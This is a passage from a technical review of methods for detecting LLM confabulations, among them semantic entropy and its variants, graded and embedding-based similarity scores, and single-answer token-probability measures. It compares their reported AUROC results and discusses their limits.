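Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the method fails even though the judge makes no logical mistake. The question asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One of the three sampled answers is 1998, and the other two are 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fall into two clusters. Semantic entropy therefore flags a correct answer as a confabulation, while sequence entropy, the cruder measure, does not. Farquhar and colleagues describe the clustering as overly sensitive, since the exact day is probably irrelevant.

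A more tolerant judge would fix this case, and *VISTA* prompts its judge to ignore differences in "detail level". But tolerance makes the transitivity problem worse. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "1 March 1998", which contradict each other. If the program clusters by connected groups, a single answer of "1998" could merge the two dates and hide a confabulation. The original algorithm would do the same if "1998" came first.

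### Scoring similarity without clusters

Some researchers no longer make a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that bidirectional entailment can treat two accurate descriptions of heating ice as different in meaning, and instead uses the average similarity of the answers' embeddings.

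Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, kept the entailment judge but turned its labels into graded weights. In the version that McCabe and colleagues describe, each direction of a comparison adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The BSkyB answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" therefore get a weight of 1.5 out of a possible 2. With $W$ as the matrix of weights and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the program computes

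$$K = e^{-t(D-W)}$$

and rescales $K$ so that its eigenvalues add up to one. The score is the entropy of those eigenvalues. Setting $t$ to 0.3, as McCabe and colleagues did, gives these values for three answers:

| The three answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same full date | 0 | 0.73 |
| One gives only the year | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| One gives a contradictory date | 0.64 | 0.99 |

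The two columns are on different scales, but only the graded score separates the BSkyB case from a real contradiction.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, use a simpler formula. With $f$ as a similarity function and $\tau$ as a scale factor, the program first adds up how similar answer $a_i$ is to all $n$ answers, itself included:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}$$

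The uncertainty is the average of $-\log S_i$ over the answers. An answer with many close neighbours has a large $S_i$, which lowers the uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is the special case where $f$ is $\tau \log(1/n)$ for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity otherwise, which makes $S_i$ the fraction of samples in answer $i$'s cluster.

Nguyen and colleagues designed their score for longer answers, which tend to fall into more clusters. For Llama 3.1 8B on the SQuAD question set, the rank correlation between average answer length and number of clusters was 0.83. Averaged over five question sets, the new score had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for semantic entropy. For four other models, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02.

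The similarity function behind these results measures shared wording instead of meaning. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in order but with gaps allowed, and scores it relative to their lengths. Counting whole words, "BSkyB's digital service was launched in 1998" scores 0.75 against "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998", although the two agree. Changing the year in the second sentence to 1999 contradicts the original, yet the two versions score 0.89 against each other. The method may work because models also vary their wording more when they are uncertain. The labels could also favour it, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference.

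McCabe and colleagues tested the same score on sentence-length answers and ranked it sixth of eleven methods, ahead of both the discrete and weighted versions of semantic entropy. Kernel language entropy was among the top three, but Nguyen and colleagues had found a comparable version of it slightly worse than discrete semantic entropy on most of the models they tested, so it is unclear which graded score is best.

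### Training a judge of factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argued that researchers had been improving the wrong part of the method. Most new scores combine the comparisons between answers in a new way but use a judge built for another task. Hoche et al. argued that the judge should decide whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question.

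They tested existing judges on sets of 1,000 answer pairs, using a similarity score that should be at or near 1 when two answers match. A general sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, gave an average of 0.91 to contradictory pairs that differed only in the key fact. The language model's own hidden states gave 0.87 to contradictory pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Entailment models instead scored some matching answers too low, giving 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths.

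Their replacement is an encoder that takes the question and one answer as input. To get training data, they sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had a larger model mark each one as correct or incorrect. Two correct answers to the same question count as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer count as different. Training pushes the similarity of equivalent pairs above that of different pairs by a margin of 0.2. To compute semantic entropy, the program groups two answers if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

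This would probably handle the BSkyB case, because a grader would accept both the year and the full date. It would work less well for a question such as "Name a piece by Beethoven", where the training rule would treat hundreds of different correct answers as equivalent. Equivalence defined by a similarity threshold isn't transitive either. If three vectors lie in a plane at successive angles of 50 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.64, but the outer two have a similarity of −0.17.

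Hoche and colleagues substituted their encoder into seven existing scores and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. Detection improved in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the time to compare twenty answers fell from 1.18 seconds to 0.03, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of processing each pair. They also tested one of the other scores with an encoder retrained without the question, and that score's average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742, with a drop in all 18 combinations.

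The gain would be smaller over a well-functioning entailment judge, and the old judge seems to have worked unusually badly in Hoche and colleagues' setup. With it, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.577 on TriviaQA, whereas Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal obtained 0.78 to 0.79 with Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, though their models and prompts were different. Hoche and colleagues' encoder also needs correctness labels for training, although the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

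### Clustering embeddings

Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal keep hard clusters but drop the entailment model. A general sentence encoder turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector. K-medoids, a clustering algorithm, then divides the vectors into $K$ groups, each centred on an actual answer. The program tries different values of $K$ and rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too spread out. It scores the rest on how compact and well separated their clusters are, and stops adding clusters when the improvement levels off.

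On five question sets and four models, the method had the best or equal-best AUROC in 15 of 20 cases, but the margins were small. For Falcon 7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy, and the reported standard deviation was 0.02 for both. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal also tuned two thresholds separately for each model and dataset by searching 450 combinations for the highest AUROC. This tuning requires questions with known answers, and ordinary semantic entropy doesn't involve it. The results support their more modest conclusion that the entailment model can be removed with little loss in performance.

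As described, the program uses a single cluster only if all the vectors are practically identical, and otherwise starts at $K = 2$. Ten differently worded answers with the same meaning would therefore get at least two clusters and a positive entropy, when it should be zero.

### Splitting paragraphs into claims

Two biographies of the same person can agree on some facts and disagree on others, so sorting whole paragraphs by meaning makes little sense. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work well either, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn a paragraph into a set of short questions:

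1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, without giving away the claim's specific facts.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding text as context.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim.
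5. The average over the six questions is the uncertainty score for the claim.

Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the paragraph said. If the model consistently gives a different answer when asked again, the claim forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.56 instead of zero. GPT-4, which wrote the biographies in the experiment, often declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unclear", Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum.

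For this task they went back to DeBERTa and relaxed the test, so that two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They relaxed it because DeBERTa missed somewhat more true entailments than the GPT models. The looser rule also suits full claims, which often contain more than a short answer. It would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same cluster.

The procedure detected false claims in the biographies better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needed about 130 extra answers per biography to check the 150 claims in the 21 biographies, not counting the calls that list the claims and write the questions. Farquhar and colleagues identify the question-writing step as the main source of errors, because some questions miss the point of the claim. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about part of a claim. Suppose a claim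 gives a person's birthplace and year of birth, and there are three questions about each. If the model is sure of the place but gives a different year every time, the average is 0.69, half the maximum, even though the model is guessing the year.

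## What semantic entropy detects and what it misses

The main evidence that semantic entropy detects wrong answers comes from the experiments that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature*. They took questions from five sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary-school word problems). Six models answered 400 test questions from each set without the supporting passages. The models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. These are the mean AUROC values over the thirty combinations of model and question set:

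| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten sampled answers, which the model then reviews | 0.698 |
| Sequence entropy | Ten sampled answers, not grouped | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | One hidden state and a trained classifier | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when prompted to judge whether its best answer is true or false. The prompt contains the model's own sampled answers, followed by its best answer, as well as up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's final hidden state whether the answer is correct.

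With 400 questions, the AUROC for one combination has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so a lead of 0.09 averaged over thirty combinations is too large to be noise. Semantic entropy also scored consistently across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models.

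Semantic entropy and sequence entropy (called naive entropy in the paper) both used ten sampled answers, so the 0.10 gap between them measures the benefit of grouping those answers by meaning, not what a detector loses by working from a single answer. Embedding regression is the only baseline that needs no extra samples, but its classifier had just 400 training questions per set, so its score of 0.687 is a poor guide to how well single-generation methods can do. The classifier also did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets.

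### False claims in biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested the paragraph version of the method on biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Discrete semantic entropy did better than asking GPT-4 directly about each claim, and it had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True).

They also measured rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy of the outputs that remain after a system discards its most uncertain ones. With nothing discarded, 70% of the claims were true. Discarding the most uncertain fifth removes 30 claims, and a perfect detector would raise accuracy to 87.5%. Semantic entropy had the best rejection accuracy until 20% of the claims had been discarded, after which P(True) was narrowly ahead.

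This is a small test. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because claims about the same person aren't independent.

### Errors that every sample repeats

When every sample repeats the same mistake, the semantic entropy is zero, and neither more samples nor a better judge of meaning would help. Such errors also limit the AUROC. If all the samples agree for 30% of the questions a model gets wrong and for 80% of those it gets right, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.82, even if every other wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

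Farquhar and colleagues attribute such errors to mechanisms other than confabulation and write that these "need to be handled separately". This distinction makes sense for organizing research, since fixing bad training data is unlikely to stop a model from guessing. It is less helpful to a user, who may trust a false answer more because it has a low uncertainty score. The computer scientist Karin Verspoor told Scientific American that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space".

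### High certainty under a changed prompt

Some high-certainty errors are not learned misconceptions. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly every time, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
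2. Ask these questions again after a new introduction, and keep those that the model now gets wrong with greedy decoding. In one version, the user is working on a big school project and asks for help in a childlike tone. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. Measure how certain the model is of the wrong answer.

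For the last step, they used the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. With Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, and a Gemma model three times as large was at least as certain of its errors.

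Any imperfect threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so these percentages don't establish that high-certainty errors are a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues provide better evidence by checking whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both introductions. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either. With semantic entropy as the certainty measure, the similarity was between 7% and 27%, depending on the model and question set, compared with 3% to 11% for random groups of errors of the same size. The high-certainty groups overlapped more than the random ones in all twelve combinations. Something about these questions seems to produce confident errors, although most of the errors in each group were specific to one introduction.

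In one example, the instruction-tuned Llama model first answered correctly that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the school-project introduction, it answered hydrogen gas, with a first-token probability of 0.98 and semantic entropy near zero.

But two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print look like correct answers. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma changed "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the standard term. Its instruction-tuned version switched the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake. If the full data contain many such cases, the true rate of high-certainty errors is lower than reported. Separately, the Alice and Bob introduction describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer the questions, so a model that continues the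 text plausibly might well give Bob a wrong answer.

The errors were also fairly uncommon. After filters removed doubtful cases, they made up 2% to 20% of answers to questions the model had previously got right, depending on the model, question set and introduction.

Even so, the school-project results show that the method does not detect every error that fits the definition of confabulation. A mention of a school project is as irrelevant to the chemistry of hydrochloric acid as the random seed is. A wrong answer that appears only after the school-project introduction is therefore a confabulation, but semantic entropy misses it because the program varies only the seed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a future extension that also varies the wording of the question, which might catch some of these errors.

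### False claims that follow other false claims

Long answers can also make a model certain of a falsehood because a false claim, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was more likely to be false if the previous one was false, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the largest.

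To test semantic entropy on these errors, Chakrabarti collected long answers to open-ended factual prompts from Qwen models and had a Claude model with web search check the claims. The DeBERTa entailment model then compared each false claim with 25 answers that the same Qwen model had given to the same prompt. Each of these answers could imply the claim, contradict it or do neither, so there were at most three clusters and the entropy could not exceed 1.10. The 2,858 false claims that began a run of errors had an average entropy between 0.26 and 0.37, depending on the model. The 10,900 false claims that followed directly averaged between 0.17 and 0.26, a drop of 28% to 34%.

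Chakrabarti says semantic entropy goes "blind" on the later claims, which is too strong for a drop of about a third. The comparison also covers only false claims, so the detector could still rank claims correctly if true claims in the same part of an answer have even lower entropy. Chakrabarti does not claim to have shown that another detector would do better.

The lower scores may not reflect certainty. If a claim is so obscure that none of the 25 other answers mentions it, all 25 fall into the "neither" cluster and the entropy is zero. This could happen more often later in a run of errors, when the model is adding details to something it made up.

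The 25 answers were also fresh responses to the prompt, not continuations of the text containing the first false claim. The test therefore doesn't directly show what happens when the model generates new answers with the false claim in its context. This can happen in the biography method of Farquhar and colleagues, which includes the preceding text with each question. If that text has already given a person the wrong profession, all the new answers about their career could agree with the mistake.

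### Semantic Energy

When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero whatever the model's token probabilities were. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover information in these cases from the logits, the raw scores $z_v$ that the software converts into probabilities. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores. If only two tokens are possible, logits of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do 25 and 23. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level is informative because logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

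Their method samples and clusters answers as before. It then averages the logits of the tokens in each answer, adds these averages over a cluster, divides by the total number of samples $M$ and reverses the sign:

$$U(C_k) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s \in C_k}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} z(s_i)$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$, and a higher $U$ means more uncertainty. Suppose there are five samples, each with an average logit of 20. If all five agree, the score is −20. If only three agree, their cluster scores −12, which means more uncertainty. If all five agree but their average logit is 15, the score is −15. The score can therefore differ between two questions that both have a semantic entropy of zero.

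Ma and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The last two columns cover only questions where all the samples had the same meaning:

| Model and question set | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy when all samples agree, AUROC | Wrong answers when all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
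| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

A system that treated zero entropy as a sign of reliability would have passed a wrong answer 44% of the time in the worst case. Semantic Energy finds some of these errors, but its performance is modest, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

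It is also unclear whether the improvement depends on logits. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any informative score would beat it. Token probabilities also differ between questions when all the samples agree, and the Bayesian estimator from Ciosek and colleagues already uses them. Ma and colleagues used only semantic entropy as a baseline, so the experiment doesn't directly compare logits with token probabilities.

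The method also has a theoretical weakness, because it depends on the overall level of the logits and the training objective doesn't fix that level. The objective depends only on the model's probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every logit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of indirect constraints, such as how the network's weights are initialized and how training limits their size. Because the method needs several samples, it doesn't reduce the amount of computation either.

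### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when none of the answers is wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. A model that gives each of these answers a third of the time has a semantic entropy of 1.10. The entropy would be the same if the model gave three different nonsensical answers equally often, and zero if it always gave the same nonsensical answer.

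Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in the possible answers, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not separate the two. This matters little for a question with one right answer, because almost any variation in meaning is a sign that the model lacks the information. But for "What is a date?" or "Name a piece by Beethoven", most of the variation may be harmless.

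As an alternative, Ilia and Aziz propose the probability that an answer is adequate, which they call PROBAR. A judge decides for each of $M$ sampled answers whether it is a reasonable reply to the prompt, and the score is the share that pass:

$$\text{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{\text{number of adequate samples}}{M}$$

The three reasonable answers about dates would give 1 and the three nonsensical ones 0.

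They compared PROBAR with semantic entropy on OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per prompt. The tasks were answering questions about a supplied passage, answering ambiguous factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC in nearly every comparison, though not on AmbigQA with the 13-billion-parameter model. The OPT models' answers on AmbigQA varied mostly in wording, so there were few cases in which semantic entropy could be high merely because a model gave several valid answers.

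In a smaller test on 50 ambiguous questions about passages, Ilia and Aziz grouped the sampled answers by hand, which removes any clustering errors by the entailment model. PROBAR still did better, even with an automatic judge of adequacy. So even a perfect test of whether two answers mean the same thing would not be enough on ambiguous questions.

PROBAR has an advantage unrelated to ambiguity, though. Its judge, Mistral-Nemo, is a newer model than OPT and checked each answer against the passage or against its own knowledge. This is close to having a better-informed model grade the answers. It would explain why PROBAR also did better on unambiguous questions, where it could catch errors that OPT repeated consistently.

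The baseline was also a modified form of semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters because they considered the AUROC scores from the unadjusted values misleading. After this change, an even split between two answers gets the same score as ten answers that all differ, although ten different answers would usually be a stronger warning. Some of PROBAR's lead may come from this adjustment.

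Ilia and Aziz still consider semantic entropy suitable where correct answers should differ only in wording, which is true of most questions in the *Nature* experiments. They also suggest using it alongside PROBAR. When semantic entropy is high, a high PROBAR would indicate a question with many good answers, and a low PROBAR would indicate ignorance.

### The clustering critique

In May 2026, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) criticized the field more broadly in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that the mainstream methods of uncertainty quantification for language models are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Such an algorithm can find groups in data, but it cannot determine whether a group corresponds to anything true. Similarly, they argue, these methods measure how stable a model's answers are and treat stability as if it were truth.

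The description fits semantic entropy, which explicitly clusters answers, and methods that estimate the number of separate meanings from a graph of similarities between answers. It is much less convincing for P(True). Chen and colleagues show that a model's hidden states form separate regions for answers with high and low P(True), and they conclude that the method performs a kind of clustering. But the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so we should expect some separation even if the method does no clustering.

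Chen and colleagues' own data are also evidence against the idea that all these methods measure the same internal stability. They ran three methods with Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions, and compared which questions each method ranked among the 30% most uncertain. The Jaccard similarity was 0.27 between semantic entropy and a graph-based method, and 0.23 between semantic entropy and P(True). Two random selections of that size would have a similarity of about 0.18. Methods that measured the same thing should agree far more often. Chen and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the scores are unreliable, which may be right.

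A stable answer can be false whether or not the uncertainty score uses clustering. Chen and colleagues place token entropy outside their clustering framework, but it too comes only from the model's own distribution and can be low for a false answer. They recognize that this problem affects any score that doesn't draw on outside evidence, including scores from one sample.

Chen and colleagues consider an objection that uncertainty scores should measure what a model believes. On this view, if the model has learned a falsehood, a good score should indicate high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They answer that a score indicating high confidence in a falsehood is "an accomplice to the error", and that researchers already treat these scores as guides to truth by evaluating them against correct answers.

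The second part of that answer weakens their charge that the field is stuck in a cycle of internal evaluation. Calculating semantic entropy doesn't require correctness labels, but calculating the AUROC of 0.790 in the *Nature* experiments did. That result shows that stability and truth were related on those questions, even if the grading was imperfect, but it can't show that the relationship holds for any particular answer.

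Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a detector can score well on average and still miss the most dangerous errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 could still miss an entire group of confident falsehoods. They propose computing the AUROC separately for the answers with the lowest uncertainty, which is close to what Ma and colleagues did for questions where all the samples agreed.

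Another of their proposals is to allow false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers and measure how many errors the detector still catches. This seems poorly suited to the problem, because so strict a limit requires a very high threshold. The test would show whether the most uncertain answers are wrong, but we would learn little about errors among the most certain ones. It would also require at least a thousand correct answers, and the *Nature* experiments had only 400 questions per set. Measuring the error rate among answers with zero entropy is a more direct test.

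As a long-term solution, Chen and colleagues recommend training detectors on labelled answers and checking individual claims against search engines or databases. Training on labels ties a detector's score to correctness, but only for questions like those in the training data. Embedding regression, a detector of this kind, did worse than semantic entropy even on questions similar to its training data. Checking claims against outside sources can catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the sources cover the claim and are correct.

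## Scores from the token probabilities of one answer

The substitutes for semantic entropy that take the least compute score a single answer from the token probabilities the model computes while generating it. They need no extra samples or entailment model, and most need no labelled examples.

### Likelihood, perplexity and token entropy

The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole answer. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens, it is

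$$\text{NLL}(s) = -\log P(s \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the length-normalized NLL, and perplexity is the exponential of that:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(\frac{\text{NLL}(s)}{N}\right)$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The NLL is 1.01, the length-normalized NLL is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1.29. A perplexity of 1.29 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.29 equally likely tokens at each step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) calls the length-normalized NLL "perplexity". Both scores rank answers in the same order, so they have the same detection AUROC.

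These scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Mean token entropy uses the whole next-token distribution at each position:

$$\text{MTE}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_v P(v \mid s_{<i}, x) \log P(v \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the NLL whatever the alternatives were. The token entropy is also 0.69 if there was a single alternative, but 2.65 if there were fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. But token entropy doesn't depend on which token the software drew. After "So long and thanks for", token entropy is always 1.21, while the next token adds 0.82 to the NLL if it is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

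An average over tokens can hide one very uncertain token among many certain ones. *HD-NDEs* (2025) therefore also lists scores that take the highest token entropy or negative log-likelihood (NLL) in a sentence, and Villani and colleagues use the whole distribution of token entropies.

### The entropy production rate

Commercial services usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, which appeared at the information-retrieval conference ECIR in 2026, adapted mean token entropy to this restriction. Their entropy production rate (EPR) sums over the top $K$ tokens only:

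$$\text{EPR}_K(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,i} \log_2 p_{k,i}$$

Here $p_{k,i}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $i$. The logarithm has base 2, so the unit is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

The formula leaves out the entropy of the less likely tokens. If there are $n$ of these, with total probability $Q$, the missing part is at most $Q \log_2(n/Q)$, its value when they are equally likely. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, the median $Q$ was below 0.0001 with $K = 10$. The software sampled from the top 50 tokens, so $n$ was 40 and the missing entropy at the median position was at most 0.002 bits. More can be missing where the next token is less predictable, up to 0.86 bits if $Q$ is 0.1. This doesn't seem to harm detection much, since Moslonka and colleagues found that for several models the AUROC stopped improving once $K$ reached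 8 to 10.

The tests of EPR used four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.746 and 0.814 on TriviaQA and between 0.625 and 0.682 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The comparison method was SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten more answers and measures how well they agree with the first. EPR did better in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, sometimes by a tiny margin. The tests did not include semantic entropy.

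A second version, WEPR, learns from answers labelled as right or wrong. Writing $h_{k,i} = -p_{k,i}\log_2 p_{k,i}$ for the contribution of the $k$-th token, its score is

$$\text{WEPR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k h_{k,i}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_i h_{k,i}$$

Logistic regression sets the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The maximum lets one uncertain token affect the score even in a long answer. After training on TriviaQA, WEPR improved on EPR by an average of 0.07 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.04 on WebQuestions, so part of what it learned was probably specific to TriviaQA.

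Moslonka and colleagues also asked 50 questions about a company's annual report, with and without the relevant pages. EPR distinguished answers written without the pages from those written with them (AUROC 0.73 to 0.91). This tests whether the model had the information, not directly whether it answered correctly.

They report that EPR sometimes raises a false alarm because the model's probability is split between different styles or sentence structures, especially at the beginning of an answer. More data or a larger $K$ would not fix this.

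### Four wordings or four cities

Token probabilities contain information about sequence entropy, which is the sum of semantic entropy and a term for variation in wording. They don't show how much each contributes to the total.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to "What is the capital of France?" In the first case they are "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". In the second they are "Paris", "Rome", "London" and "Madrid". Each string has a probability of 0.25 in both cases, so its NLL and the sequence entropy are both ln 4, or 1.39. The semantic entropy is zero in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

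Token entropies don't distinguish the two cases either. In both cases, the four answers all begin with different tokens. If we assume that the model is certain of every token after the first, the token entropy is 1.39 at the first position and zero everywhere else. Only averaging over tokens changes the numbers, and it does so because the answers differ in length, which is irrelevant here. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "Paris" are equally likely and mean the same thing. Counting each word and the end marker as one token, the first has five tokens and a length-normalized NLL of 0.28, while the second has two tokens and a length-normalized NLL of 0.69.

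The wording term is never negative, so low sequence entropy implies low semantic entropy, but high sequence entropy may reflect only varied wording. One very probable string is nearly as informative as low sequence entropy. If it has a probability of 0.95 and the remaining probability is spread over a hundred other meanings, the semantic entropy is at most 0.43. But if a string has a probability of 0.25, the semantic entropy can still be zero, because all the other strings may have the same meaning. We should therefore expect these scores to give false alarms on facts that the model consistently gets right but can express in many ways.

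The shortcut is nearly exact for short answers with one standard wording, because the wording term is then close to zero and sequence entropy almost equals semantic entropy. If every possible answer is also a single token, the token entropy at the first position equals the semantic entropy, with no sampling error. Scores based on the first answer token rely on conditions close to these.

Many trivia questions nearly meet these conditions. Kuhn and colleagues found that length normalization had no effect on how well sequence entropy performed on TriviaQA, but a large effect on CoQA, where some reference answers are longer.

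NLL needs a further condition to rank questions in the same order as semantic entropy, because it uses the probability of only one string. If there are only two possible answers, each with one wording, the NLL of the more likely answer gives the same ranking as semantic entropy. With more answers, the rankings can differ. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.5, the NLL of that answer is 0.69, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 if there is one alternative and 2.65 if there are fifty equally likely alternatives.

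### Estimating sequence entropy from one answer

Even the total, sequence entropy, is hard to measure with one answer. With $S$ as the answer string and $S_i$ as its $i$-th token, the chain rule of entropy gives

$$H(S \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[\sum_{i} H(S_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right]$$

Sequence entropy equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, including the entropy at the end marker's position, averaged over answers sampled from the model's full distribution. The sum from a single sampled answer is therefore an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy. The NLL of a sampled answer is also an unbiased estimate, because sequence entropy is defined as the average of $-\log P(s \mid x)$ over the model's own answers.

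Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Suppose a question asks for the birth year of an obscure person. The model writes "Unknown" with probability 0.6, and otherwise writes "In" followed by one of a hundred equally likely years. The sequence entropy and the semantic entropy are both 2.52, since all the answers differ in meaning. But any single answer gives an estimate far from 2.52. The sum of token entropies is 0.67 if the sampled answer is "Unknown" and 5.28 if it names a year, and the NLL is 0.51 in the first case and 5.52 in the second.

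Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but the guarantee no longer holds. The greedy answer in this example is always "Unknown", so the sum of token entropies is always 0.67. The greedy path never reaches the positions where the model is most uncertain. Sampling at a low temperature or with cut-offs causes a milder form of the same problem.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced both estimates for machine translation and speech recognition. They suggest that the token-entropy estimate may be more stable because it uses the whole distribution at each position instead of one token's probability. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) argues that the variance of the token-entropy estimate never exceeds that of the NLL.

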